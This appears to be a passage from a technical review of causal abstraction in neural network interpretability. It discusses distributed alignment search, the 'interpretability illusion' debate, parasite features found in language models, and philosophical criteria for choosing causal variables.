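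Sutter and colleagues show in *Parasite Features* that an interchange intervention on one coordinate of a linear map always has the form

h_new = h_base + [r · (h_source − h_base)] w.

The read direction r, which is the first row of φ, measures how much the source and the base differ in the feature. The write direction w, which is the first column of φ's inverse, determines where the state moves. So r depends only on the feature's own coordinate, while w depends on all the others too. In the example, r is (1, 0) for both maps, but w is (1, 0) for the first and (1, 3) for the second.

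With a rotation, an intervention must read and write along the same direction. This limits the side effect but doesn't remove it, because copying along a direction halfway between g and n turns part of a difference in gender into a change in number. In the example, copying along that direction from a sentence about one woman raises n from −2 to −1, which is too little to make the verb plural, and no other rotation raises n further. But if the two genders were at −4 and 4 along g, copying along the same direction would raise n from −2 to 2, and the verb would become plural.

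### A disconnected direction and a dormant one

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda describe how the directions DAS finds can mislead in this way. Their smallest example is a network that outputs its input x. Its hidden neurons (h₁, h₂, h₃) take the values (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃.

Neuron h₁ is disconnected. It varies with the input but has no effect on the output at any value. Neuron h₂ is dormant. It is 0 for every input, so copying its value from one input to another does nothing, but any other value would change the output. Neuron h₃ carries the input to the output.

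Let the base input be 1 and the source input 5. Copying h₁ or h₂ alone leaves the output at 1, and copying h₃ changes it to 5. Copying along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ also changes it to 5, because the two inputs produce different values of h₁ and the patch adds half of that difference to h₂. The new state is (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Interchange intervention accuracy would be perfect for both h₃ and the halfway direction.

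Makelov and colleagues then looked for this effect in GPT-2 small, using the indirect object task. An earlier study had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on whether the giver's name came first or second, that heads in later layers use this to pick the other name, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes almost nothing. An MLP expands the state at one text position into a longer vector, transforms each entry, and compresses the result. In GPT-2 small, it compresses 3,072 dimensions to 768, so changes to the longer vector along at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on anything later.

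DAS nevertheless found a direction in the expanded vector that seemed to encode the order of the names. The table compares it with a direction that DAS found in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The first results column shows the share of the model's preference for the right name that the patch removed. A value above 100% means that the patched model prefers the wrong name on average.

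| What the patch copies | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP vector | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

(No direction in the residual stream is strictly disconnected, so in the fifth row they removed the part that three heads known to use the name order cannot detect.)

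The direction in the residual stream works about as well without its disconnected part, and copying the whole vector also works about as well. In the MLP, removing the disconnected part eliminates most of the effect, and copying the whole vector slightly strengthens the right answer. Overfitting does not explain the difference, because the test sentences used new names, objects and templates. DAS found a direction with a stronger effect after the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, so such a direction doesn't depend on anything the layer has learned.

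The MLP might instead hold two signals about the order of the names that normally cancel, and patching along one direction might separate them. Makelov and colleagues concede that they have no definition of the true explanation that would exclude this. They consider it unlikely because a similar direction should exist in every MLP between a component that writes a feature and one that reads it, and it would be surprising if all those MLPs took part. They also doubt that strong signals often cancel almost exactly.

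### A test that cannot tell the two directions apart

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that a faithful direction will usually have a disconnected part too, because the activations that inputs produce can have components in directions that later weights ignore.

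Even h₃ has a part that doesn't affect the output. The unit vector (0, 0, 1) is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8) and (0, 0.4, 0.2), and the first has no effect because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Wu and colleagues calculate that copying only the second part from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The test would then reject h₃, the one direction that was supposed to be obviously faithful.

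Their figure depends on leaving the second part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1 before patching. This restores the full output of 5, although Wu and colleagues say it would make the loss larger. The test still fails, however, because the halfway direction also gives 5 after rescaling (and 2.6 without it). This network's output depends only on the state's component along (0, 2, 1), so both candidates reduce to that direction once their disconnected parts are removed.

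A rotation of the hidden state shows how evenly matched the candidates are. Makelov and colleagues note that in suitably rotated coordinates, the halfway direction takes over the role of h₃:

| Direction | Value for input x | Weight in the output | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | x | 0 | disconnected |
| h₂ | 0 | 2 | dormant |
| h₃ | x | 1 | carries the signal |
| (1, −1, 2)/√6 | 1.22x | 0 | disconnected |
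| (1, −1, −1)/√3 | 0 | −1.73 | dormant |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 0.71x | 1.41 | carries the signal |

In the second set of coordinates, h₃ is a mixture of a disconnected direction and a dormant one. Wu and colleagues conclude that the network has more than one correct description, because linear algebra has no preferred coordinates. Makelov and colleagues reply that in a real model, a similar change of coordinates would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream that bypasses it. They think the boundaries between components are meaningful because attention heads and MLPs seem to do different kinds of work.

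The two groups also disagree about how to interpret the GPT-2 results. The patch in the MLP flipped only 4.2% of the answers, although the model gets over 90% right, and Wu and colleagues regard this as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues count partial effects because several components often contribute to one signal, and three contributions of this size would flip the answer. But the groups agree about where the model holds the name order. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, DAS reached about 70% accuracy in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP.

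A further experiment by Makelov and colleagues is weaker evidence of an illusion. In GPT-2 XL, they found single directions in MLPs that could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the effect again disappeared when they removed the disconnected part. But they trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction supports only the uninteresting hypothesis "return the source's answer", and would probably fail on other facts.

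### Parasite features

The dispute concerned directions with no effect on the output at all. The gender example doesn't require such a direction, because a model may use g elsewhere, for instance to choose between "he" and "she". Sutter and colleagues therefore define a broader class of spurious features. A discriminative direction separates two classes of input, such as masculine and feminine subjects. A steering direction changes the output predictably when an experimenter moves the state along it. If the two are causally unrelated and an alignment map uses the first to move the state along the second, the map has found a parasite feature.

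Their theorem gives three conditions under which some invertible linear map can do this:

- **Steerability.** States above δ_steer along the steering direction give one output, and states below −δ_steer give the other.
- **Discrimination.** One class of inputs lies above δ_disc along the discriminative direction, and the other lies below −δ_disc.
- **Separation.** The two directions are not parallel, and gap / spread > (max + δ_steer) / (2δ_disc).

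The gap is the smallest distance between a natural state and a steering threshold. The spread is the largest difference between two inputs of the same class along the discriminative direction. The maximum is the greatest distance of any natural state from zero along the steering direction.

The inequality guarantees that a suitable exchange rate k exists, where k is the distance the state moves along the steering direction for each unit of difference along the discriminative direction. k must be large enough that copying between classes always moves the state across the threshold, and small enough that copying within a class never does. In the gender example, if all subjects are singular, so that n is always −2, and g varies between 0.9 and 1.1 for women and between −1.1 and −0.9 for men, then the gap is 1, the spread is 0.2, the maximum is 2 and δ_disc is 0.9. Any k between 3/1.8, or about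 1.7, and 1/0.2 = 5 will work, including the example's value of 3.

The theorem also strictly applies only to networks that already solve the task, a condition that its statement omits. The theorem about unrestricted maps likewise applies to such networks. The proof shows that copying between two inputs of the same class leaves the network's output unchanged, but that output matches the algorithm's only if the network's original output did. For example, when the base and the source are each about one woman, a model with normal English grammar produces a singular verb, whereas the gender algorithm requires a plural one.

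A separate theorem covers rotations, which cannot amplify the difference they read. The theorem requires that δ_disc exceed max + δ_steer, and that the within-class spreads along the two directions sum to less than twice the gap. With genders at −1 and 1, the example fails the first requirement, because δ_disc is about 1 and max + δ_steer is 3. With genders at −4 and 4, it passes.

### Gender and verb number in Pythia-1B

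To test whether parasites occur in trained models, Sutter and colleagues used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the whole hidden state, then stretches the plane of the first two coordinates by different amounts along two perpendicular axes. The intervention swaps the first coordinate. The stretch lets the write direction differ from the read direction.

Their first task is deliberately absurd. In the high-level model, a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one, although every subject is singular. They trained the map on 400 pairs of sentences for Pythia-1B, which handles both gender and number agreement well. For pairs with the same gender, they trained it to leave the output unchanged. On new sentences, swapping the "gender" coordinate strongly shifted the model towards the verb form that fits the absurd rule, in many layers.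 Rotations had a weaker but noticeable effect.

The richer map's advantage varied between models. In Qwen2-1.5B, the richer map at its best layer multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17, compared with 8 for the best rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the richer map multiplied the odds by about 12 and the rotation by about 13. Sutter and colleagues don't know why, but they mention that plain rotations may find parasites in that model.

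They obtained a similar result with reviews in Llama 3.1 8B. Whether a sentence such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" is positive depends on its adjectives, but the map used the topic, food or entertainment, to control whether the model called the sentiment positive or negative. It multiplied the odds of the intended answer by about 37, even though the test sentences contained only nouns and adjectives that were absent from training. Testing φ on new inputs exposed some of the unrestricted maps, but it gives little protection here because both directions are real and general, and only the connection between them is spurious.

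### The carried one in Llama 3.1 8B

An alignment map that joins unrelated directions does little harm when it supports the hypothesis that gender controls verb number, because nobody would propose that hypothesis. The carried one in addition is a more serious case. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) test the hypothesis that language models add two-digit numbers with a variable that is 1 if the ones digits add up to at least 10, and 0 otherwise. In their worked example, the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, which has no carry. Copying the variable from the source into the base should change the answer from 42 to 32.

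DAS did poorly on this variable even in its best layers, scoring 65% in Llama 3.1 8B and 35% in Gemma 2 2B. Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma results as chance and the Llama results as faint signs of success. They suggest that the models may not have this variable or may represent it non-linearly, and they hope that more complex feature spaces will do better.

The slightly richer map did better. In layer 20 of Llama, it made the carried one control the answer with at least 96.6% accuracy on held-out sums. Sutter and colleagues then trained the same kind of map to make the carried one change the answer by each amount from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. Every version also reached at least 96.6%, though no sensible method of addition uses the carried one to add 3. A researcher who had tested only 10 could easily have reported finding the missing variable.

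This proves that the map can create an artificial effect of the carried one, but the effect of 10 may still be real, because the same manipulation might also work on a network that really used a carried one. More direct evidence comes from what Sutter and colleagues call intervention landscapes. They took the plane of the map's first two coordinates, moved randomly chosen prompts to points across it, and recorded how the output changed at each point.

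For the carried one, sums with a carry and sums without one form separate clusters along one diagonal of the plane. The output changes along the other diagonal but is constant across the region containing both clusters, so moving a sum between clusters does not change the answer. The answer changes only when the experimenter copies one coordinate and keeps the other, which moves the state outside both clusters. The landscape for gender and verb number has the same structure, and so does the constructed example. Copying z₁ alone raises n to 4, but copying both z₁ and z₂ = n − 3g from a sentence about one woman gives (1, −2) and a singular verb.

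As a control, Sutter and colleagues fitted the same kind of map to the grammatical number of the subject, a feature that Pythia-1B should have. In layer 2, where the map worked best, each cluster lay in the region of its own output. Moving a singular subject's state to the plural cluster made a plural verb more likely, as expected if the model uses the feature.

### Ablation as a test of necessity

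An interchange experiment tests whether changing a feature is enough to change the output, while ablation tests whether the network needs the feature. Sutter and colleagues used the map to find a plane for the carried one in layer 20 of Llama. When they removed that plane, the model's accuracy on two-digit sums fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing a random plane instead left accuracy at 99.12% ± 0.13 over ten trials.

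If this plane held the only copy of the carried 1 that the model used, removing it should have reduced accuracy far more. Of the 100 possible pairs of ones digits, 45 add up to at least 10, so a model that stopped carrying would get close to half of all sums wrong. The small drop in accuracy is good evidence that later layers don't rely on this plane for the tens digit.

The result is weaker evidence that they ignore the plane. An accuracy of 98.8% is slightly outside the range for random planes, so the removal may have done some harm. Sutter and colleagues also point out that language models can compensate for ablated components, so a component can be in use without being necessary. The result also doesn't show that the model lacks a carried one, because the model might represent it elsewhere or non-linearly. Ablation cannot test the gender feature because the model doesn't follow the absurd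 rule even before ablation, so there is no performance to reduce.

### Defining "causally unrelated"

A feature is a parasite only if the two directions are causally unrelated. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that they use "causally unrelated" informally, and they offer two conditions that they consider generally sufficient for it but not necessary.

One condition is that the directions should track features that are conceptually distinct and causally unrelated in the training data, such as the subject's gender and the verb's number in English. A researcher can apply this condition only if she knows which features the directions track and how those features are related. She knows this for gender and number, but the condition doesn't help with addition, where the carried one determines the tens digit.

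The other condition is that moving the hidden state along the discriminative direction should not affect the decision boundary that the steering direction sets. In the constructed example, increasing g has no effect on the verb if n stays fixed, but it does if n − 3g stays fixed. The condition holds in one set of coordinates and fails in the other, so it cannot be used to choose between them. Perpendicular directions are not a reliable sign of independence either, because a linear change of coordinates can make any two non-parallel directions perpendicular. The landscapes are useful for showing whether each cluster lies in the region of its own output, which does not depend on angles.

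Checking whether the patched state is natural is not enough. If the second map held n − 2g fixed, setting the gender to feminine would move the state from (−1, −2) to (1, 2). A test for divergent representations would not detect a problem, because (1, 2) is exactly the state for a sentence about several women.

A better check compares the change an intervention makes with the difference between hidden states on natural inputs. The hidden state for a sentence about one woman differs from that for a sentence about one man by (2, 0), whereas the map that holds n − 2g fixed moves the state by (2, 4). The researcher can measure all the hidden states this check needs, but the result depends on which sentences she chooses. If all the women in her sample were in groups and all the men were alone, the natural difference would also be (2, 4), and the spurious map would pass. To prevent this, she has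 to vary gender while keeping number constant, which requires already knowing that number matters.

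## Whether anything independent settles the choice of map

A researcher studying an unfamiliar network may not know which other features affect the output, so she needs some other reason to count one change to the neurons, rather than another, as setting a feature. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) shows what can go wrong if that reason comes from the model she is testing.

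### Blaming the experiment for a failed prediction

They distinguish actions that people perform in the world, such as putting a patient on a diet, from interventions inside a model, such as replacing the equation for total cholesterol with a constant. An interpretation specifies which actions count as which interventions, much as ω specifies which low-level interventions count as which high-level ones. A model is valid under an interpretation if every action that counts as an intervention has the results the model predicts for that intervention.

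An invented dialogue shows why the rule matters. Omar has measured two correlated quantities, A and B, which both average 0, and he wants to know which causes the other. Sofia is sure that A causes B, so she predicts that if he sets B to 5, A will still vary around 0. His first attempt leaves B varying, so she asks him to try again. His second fixes B at 5 but also fixes A at 1, and Sofia objects that he has intervened on A too. On the third attempt, B is always 5 and A varies as before, and she says she was right.

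Sofia would not have accepted any other result. Someone who believed that B causes A could have used the same procedure. Given Omar's data, that model predicts that setting B to 5 moves the average of A to 2.5. That person would have dismissed the third attempt as an intervention on both quantities and asked Omar to continue until A averaged 2.5.

Sofia's rule is just the mathematical definition of an intervention, applied to the world. An action counts as setting B if it gives B the right value, leaves every other mechanism as the model describes it, and creates no new dependencies. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that an action meets these conditions exactly when its results match the model's prediction. They call this interpretation of interventions circular. Under this interpretation, every model that fits the data collected without interventions is valid, and no experiment can refute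 such a model.

### Four reasonable requirements that lead back to the circle

One might hope to find a better rule by listing the properties it should have. Jørgensen and colleagues consider four:

- An action with exactly the results that the model predicts for an intervention counts as that intervention.
- No action counts as two interventions for which the model predicts different results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions the researcher is considering.
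- An action that creates dependencies ruled out by the model's graph does not count as an intervention.

They prove that any interpretation with all four properties is circular, at least for actions that change the distribution of the variables. Suppose some action counts as setting B to 5. It creates no forbidden dependencies, so the model must contain an intervention that predicts exactly what happened, even if that intervention replaces every mechanism at once. The researcher can add this intervention to her list, and the action must then count as this intervention while still counting as setting B to 5. But no action counts as two interventions with different predictions, so the model's prediction for setting B to 5 must also match what happened.

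A rule that lets experiments refute models therefore has to give up at least one of these properties. One option is to let an action count as several interventions. It then counts as setting B to 5 if it makes B equal 5 when B would normally behave differently, even if it also changes the mechanisms of other variables. (It still must not create forbidden dependencies.)

Total cholesterol shows how this rule works. In a simplified version of the example, LDL and HDL vary independently around 0, and a heart disease score equals 2 × LDL − HDL plus noise. In data collected without interventions, the score rises by 0.5 on average for each extra unit of total cholesterol. An action that raises average LDL by 1 also raises the average total by 1, so it counts as an intervention on the total. A model in which the total causes heart disease predicts that the score will rise by 0.5, but it rises by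 2. The rule does not allow the action to be reinterpreted as some other intervention. A model in which heart disease causes total cholesterol also fails, so no causal model containing only these two variables is valid under the rule.

The rule can also reject a correct model. Sofia's model is correct in the example, but the rule now counts Omar's second attempt as setting B to 5, and the result of that attempt contradicts her model.

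A more lenient rule accepts only the simplest action that sets the variable, but then the result depends on how the researcher measures simplicity. In one example, a person can go to any of six places, and two of the three on the left bring a reward. The model predicts that going left brings a reward two times out of three. This is correct if the simplest way to go left is to choose one of the three places at random, but wrong if it is to walk to the nearest one, which never brings a reward.

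### Abstraction without validity

The definitions of causal abstraction relate one model to another, not a model to the world. Jørgensen and colleagues show in an appendix that such a relation need not preserve validity, even if τ determines ω as Beckers and Halpern require.

In one example, the low-level model has one variable, X, which is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4. The high-level model has two independent coin flips, Y₁ and Y₂, and the map τ sets them to the binary digits of X − 1. Setting X to 1 therefore counts as setting both flips to 0, and the high-level model is a τ-abstraction. But under the rule that lets an action count as several interventions, setting X to 1 also counts as setting Y₂ alone to 0. The high-level model then predicts that Y₁ will still be a fair coin, but setting X to 1 always makes Y₁ 0. Under this rule, then, the valid low-level model has an invalid abstraction.

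Conversely, a coarser model can be valid when the low-level model is not. In another example, X₃ is the sum of X₁, X₂ and noise. An action that sets both X₁ and X₂ also counts as setting X₁ alone, which makes the low-level model invalid. A model that contains only the sum X₁ + X₂ and its effect is valid, although it is not a τ-abstraction.

The coin-flip example shows that two sensible rules can give different results for the same model, so the researcher needs a reason for using one of them. It does not prove that τ-abstraction is defective. Beckers and Halpern's rule classifies "set X to 1" as an intervention on both coin flips and not on either alone, and the high-level model is right under that classification.

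Jørgensen and colleagues also argue that causal abstraction leads to a regress. An action counts as a particular high-level intervention if it counts as a low-level intervention that ω maps to that high-level one. But something has to determine which actions count as low-level interventions. If this takes a third model at a still lower level, the same question arises for that model. The regress stops only at a level where nobody disputes what an action does, and they think most sciences have no such level.

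### How far the problem reaches into networks

They name neural networks as an exception, in which the regress ends at the neurons. If an experimenter sets h₁ to 3, nobody can attribute a surprising output to an accidental change in h₂, because anyone can check the code and the activations.

The circle can reappear one level up, however, when a patch meant to set S gives the wrong output. The researcher can conclude that her high-level model is wrong, or she can say that the patch did not set S and look for a better alignment map. Distributed alignment search automates the second response by adjusting φ until the patches have the effects that the high-level model predicts. If φ can be any invertible map, the result closely resembles Sofia's, because every algorithm that solves the task then passes under the mild conditions of the theorem by Sutter and colleagues.

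Restricting φ to rotations and testing it on new pairs of inputs partly removes the circularity, because the researcher has to decide what counts as setting S before she sees the test results. But parasite features can pass such tests, so passing them does not guarantee that she has found the right variable.

Examining the neurons also helps less when the intervention is not an edit to activations. Jørgensen and colleagues mention making a language model more honest, which a developer could try by training it on human feedback or on a written set of principles. The two procedures change the weights differently. Researchers can record every change, but they have no shared understanding of whether both procedures count as the same intervention on honesty.

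### Proportionality

Philosophers have proposed criteria for choosing causal variables that could apply here. One is Stephen Yablo's principle of proportionality, under which a cause should include just enough detail to account for its effect. In his example, a bird pecks at any shade of red, so "scarlet" is too specific a cause and "coloured" is too general. In Woodward's version, a description of the cause should convey how the effect would vary and leave out distinctions that make no difference to it.

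Proportionality requires that hidden states with the same value of a network feature have the same effect and that states with different values have different effects. In the network with Y = a₁ + a₂, the sum S meets both requirements if the effect is Y. If the effect is only whether Y is greater than 3, S is too detailed, and the proportional feature is whether S is greater than 3.

The criterion therefore selects a feature only after the researcher has chosen an effect. For a language model, she might choose the complete output, a probability for every possible next token. But two hidden states are unlikely to produce exactly the same probabilities, so the proportional feature would be almost as detailed as the hidden state itself. If she chooses a narrower effect, such as whether the verb is singular, she gets a simpler feature, and if she chooses the pronoun instead, she gets a different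 one.

### Conditional irrelevance

Woodward has also proposed a criterion called conditional irrelevance. Low-level variables may affect an outcome, but they are conditionally irrelevant to it if changing them makes no further difference once the high-level variables are fixed. This criterion resembles the agreement condition, except that the researcher cannot leave realizers out of the family in order to satisfy it.

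The criterion is demanding. In the network with f = h₁ − h₂ and y = h₁ + h₂, the states (h₁, h₂) = (3, 1) and (2, 0) both give f = 2, but y is 4 in the first and 2 in the second. So f fails the criterion as a summary of what determines y, although it could still count as a cause under Woodward's amended definition of an intervention.

The criterion also handles the example of gender and verb number correctly. With gender g fixed at 1, the verb is singular if n is −2 and plural if n is 4, so gender fails. With number fixed, changing gender never changes the verb, so number passes. This result depends only on how the researcher reads each feature from the hidden state, not on the other coordinates of φ, which determined the result of an interchange intervention in the same example.

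A single feature seldom fully determines an output, so in practice she has to apply the criterion to all the variables in her high-level model together. Adding variables makes the criterion easier to satisfy. If the model includes both coordinates of the spurious map, z₁ = g and z₂ = n − 3g, fixing them fixes the whole hidden state, so nothing else can make a difference and the model passes. It correctly predicts that changing gender changes the verb if n − 3g stays the same.

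### Which variables may compete?

Laura Franklin-Hall argued in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's "Variables Problem"* (2016) that proportionality depends on the choice of variables and their values. If the bird's targets can only be scarlet or cyan, "scarlet" is a perfectly proportional cause of pecking, since each value of the variable has a different effect. In her view, the obvious remedy of requiring the values to cover every possibility creates the opposite problem, because the most proportional cause is then a long disjunction of everything that would make the bird peck.

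Both problems occur in networks. In the earlier example where a network reads numbers as digits or words and outputs a − c, the neuron a is a perfectly proportional cause of the output when all the inputs are digits. It stops being one once the researcher includes words, and the criterion gives her no basis for deciding whether to include them.

The network counterpart of the long disjunction is the feature "whatever answer the later layers will give from this hidden state". Every layer of every deterministic network has this feature. It is perfectly proportional to the answer, and once it is fixed, no change to the neurons in that layer affects the answer. Yet it explains nothing about how the network works. Proportionality and conditional irrelevance can rule out features that summarise a network badly, but ruling out this one requires a further standard, such as a simple definition of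 the feature or a role in several tasks.

### Counting the abstractions of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations pass the usual tests in networks small enough to search extensively. Their first network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes exclusive or (XOR), which is True if exactly one of its two inputs is True.

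In one study, researchers wrote down two algorithms that build XOR from simpler logical operations, then searched a network for groups of neurons that could serve as each algorithm's variables. They found 159 assignments with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, including some for each algorithm. They also found 85 circuits, which are parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed. On average, each circuit could be consistently read as a set of logical operations in about 536 ways.

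Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 to about 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the options to one either.

These totals overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they put the same algorithm in different places, but a network may hold two copies of a variable. XOR also has only four inputs, apart from added noise, so an experimenter has few ways to distinguish between hypotheses. Richer behaviour may narrow the choice. When the researchers trained networks on several logical operations at once, the number of explanations fell significantly up to four operations and did not change significantly after that.

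Two different algorithms passed every test on the same network. This result is harder to explain away because the tests used only groups of neurons, not a flexible alignment map, so restricting φ to the simplest possible map would not have produced a unique answer.

### Testing the tests

Some of those explanations might have failed a stricter test. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) checked how well more than thirty metrics separate good abstractions from bad ones. They simulated ten systems whose high-level explanations are well understood, including a gas, a predator-prey population, a microprocessor, and a transformer compiled from a known program. For each system they wrote the high-level model and the abstraction map by hand, then made versions with deliberate errors.

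Metrics that compare only ordinary behaviour, or only the information in the two models, were unreliable. Metrics based on interventions did best. In further experiments, however, IIA, which compares only outputs, detected just two of six subtle errors that the researchers had planted.

They propose a replacement, the causal abstraction error (CAE). In one version, the experimenter randomly chooses a high-level intervention and a realizer for it, then compares the resulting high-level variables in the two models. She also disturbs the low-level variables that the abstraction ignores. If those variables are irrelevant, this should not change the high-level result. CAE detected all six errors, compared with four without the disturbances.

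The disturbances test the assumption that the ignored variables do not matter, which constructive abstraction does not test. CAE also needs fairly few interventions. For most systems, about 30 were enough to detect a bad abstraction reliably. Rare errors take more. In one test, the wrong model of the compiled transformer failed only when the first number in a list was the smallest, and the number of interventions required grew in proportion to the length of the list.

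However, CAE scores a high-level model and a map that somebody has already supplied, and does not choose the map itself. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently contrived map could still pass. The benchmark's correct maps come from physics, engineering and biology, where people had already agreed on the useful variables, but nobody has a comparable list for a large language model.

The metric also doesn't specify which low-level states make a fair test. Random realizers and disturbances can put a network into states that no input produces. In one of the experiments, disturbing the ignored variables raised the error of the correct abstraction and made it harder to distinguish from the wrong one. A researcher explaining a network's normal operation might exclude such states, while one concerned about unusual inputs or later edits might include them.

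### Which evidence supports which claim

Even a good metric supports only some of the claims that researchers make about features. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims with Judea Pearl's three-level hierarchy. Associational claims are about what occurs together, and interventional claims are about what happens when someone changes something. Counterfactual claims are about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence for one level does not establish a claim at a higher level. The table gives examples based on theirs:

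| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts refusals from a layer's activations | The layer contains information about refusal | Whether the model uses the information |
| Patching a component changes the output | Changing the component is enough to change the output on the tested prompts | Whether the component is necessary, or the only one that works |
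| Adding a direction to the activations makes refusals more common | The direction gives some control over refusal | Whether the model has a variable for refusal |

A pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers found that about half of the claims could be read more strongly than the evidence supported. The study classified claims partly by verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use loosely, so it is better evidence of ambiguous language than of false findings.

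The view that counterfactual claims are especially hard to verify seems too pessimistic for neurons, because an experimenter can rerun a deterministic network on the same prompt with one activation changed and see what the output would have been. Counterfactual claims about features are harder to verify, because "would the model have refused if feature S had been higher?" has no definite answer until someone specifies what else stays the same.

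Joshi and colleagues recommend stating which explanations the evidence does not distinguish. For example, if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, a method that learns from those changes cannot separate them. Joshi and colleagues add that some uses need less precision than others. A researcher who only wants to classify hidden states can use any invertible linear change of coordinates, since it preserves whether a flat boundary can separate the classes, but editing a single piece of knowledge requires finding the individual coordinates.

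### Is the map a hypothesis or a convention?

Someone who regards the map as an empirical hypothesis can argue that maps sometimes fail. No linear map made the false claim about matching inputs pass in the small network that computes "x₁ and x₂", and distributed alignment search could not find the identity of the first object in the equality network. Researchers who fix the type of map in advance, and require it to work on new inputs, risk failure in a way that Sofia never did. The XOR network might then have many explanations because there is too little evidence, as when several theories fit a few early observations.

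Some evidence also suggests that different algorithms produce differences in a network's hidden states that do not depend on a researcher's labels. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) built transformers that each use one of six known methods to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four methods sort the list and two count. The researchers made 100 variants of each method, then compared hidden states without labels for the method each network used. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity averaged 0.43 among the sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting, but the comparison assumes that linear changes of coordinates do not matter. Sun and Toneva also found that a definition of "the same algorithm" gives pathological results unless it refers to a chosen level of description.

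Someone who regards the map as partly a convention can accept all of this and point to the network with y = 2h₁ + h₂. There, three maps gave S = h₁ + h₂ three different effects on y because each held a different coordinate fixed. The maps all predict the same result for every edit to the neurons, so more data will never show that only one is true. Joshi and colleagues compare such alternatives to Cartesian and polar coordinates, which describe the same geometry. Jørgensen and colleagues likewise conclude that a system has no unique causal representation.

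This argument is convincing for the three maps, but it doesn't make every choice of map conventional. Two researchers can check whether they disagree by translating their claims into predictions about particular edits to the neurons. "Raising S by 1 while h₂ stays fixed raises y by 2" and "raising S by 1 while h₁ stays fixed raises y by 1" are both true, so the researchers would be mistaken to argue about *the* effect of S on y without saying what stays fixed. But if one of them claims that y depends on S alone, that claim is false, because (3, 1) and (1, 3) have the same S and different y.

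A practical purpose can supply the missing condition. Suppose a developer expects further training to raise S and wants to know how y will change. If the training changes only the weights that feed into h₁, each extra unit of S adds 2 to y. If it raises both neurons equally, each unit adds 1.5. She can train a copy of the network and measure how the neurons change, just as a doctor can measure whether a diet raises HDL or LDL.
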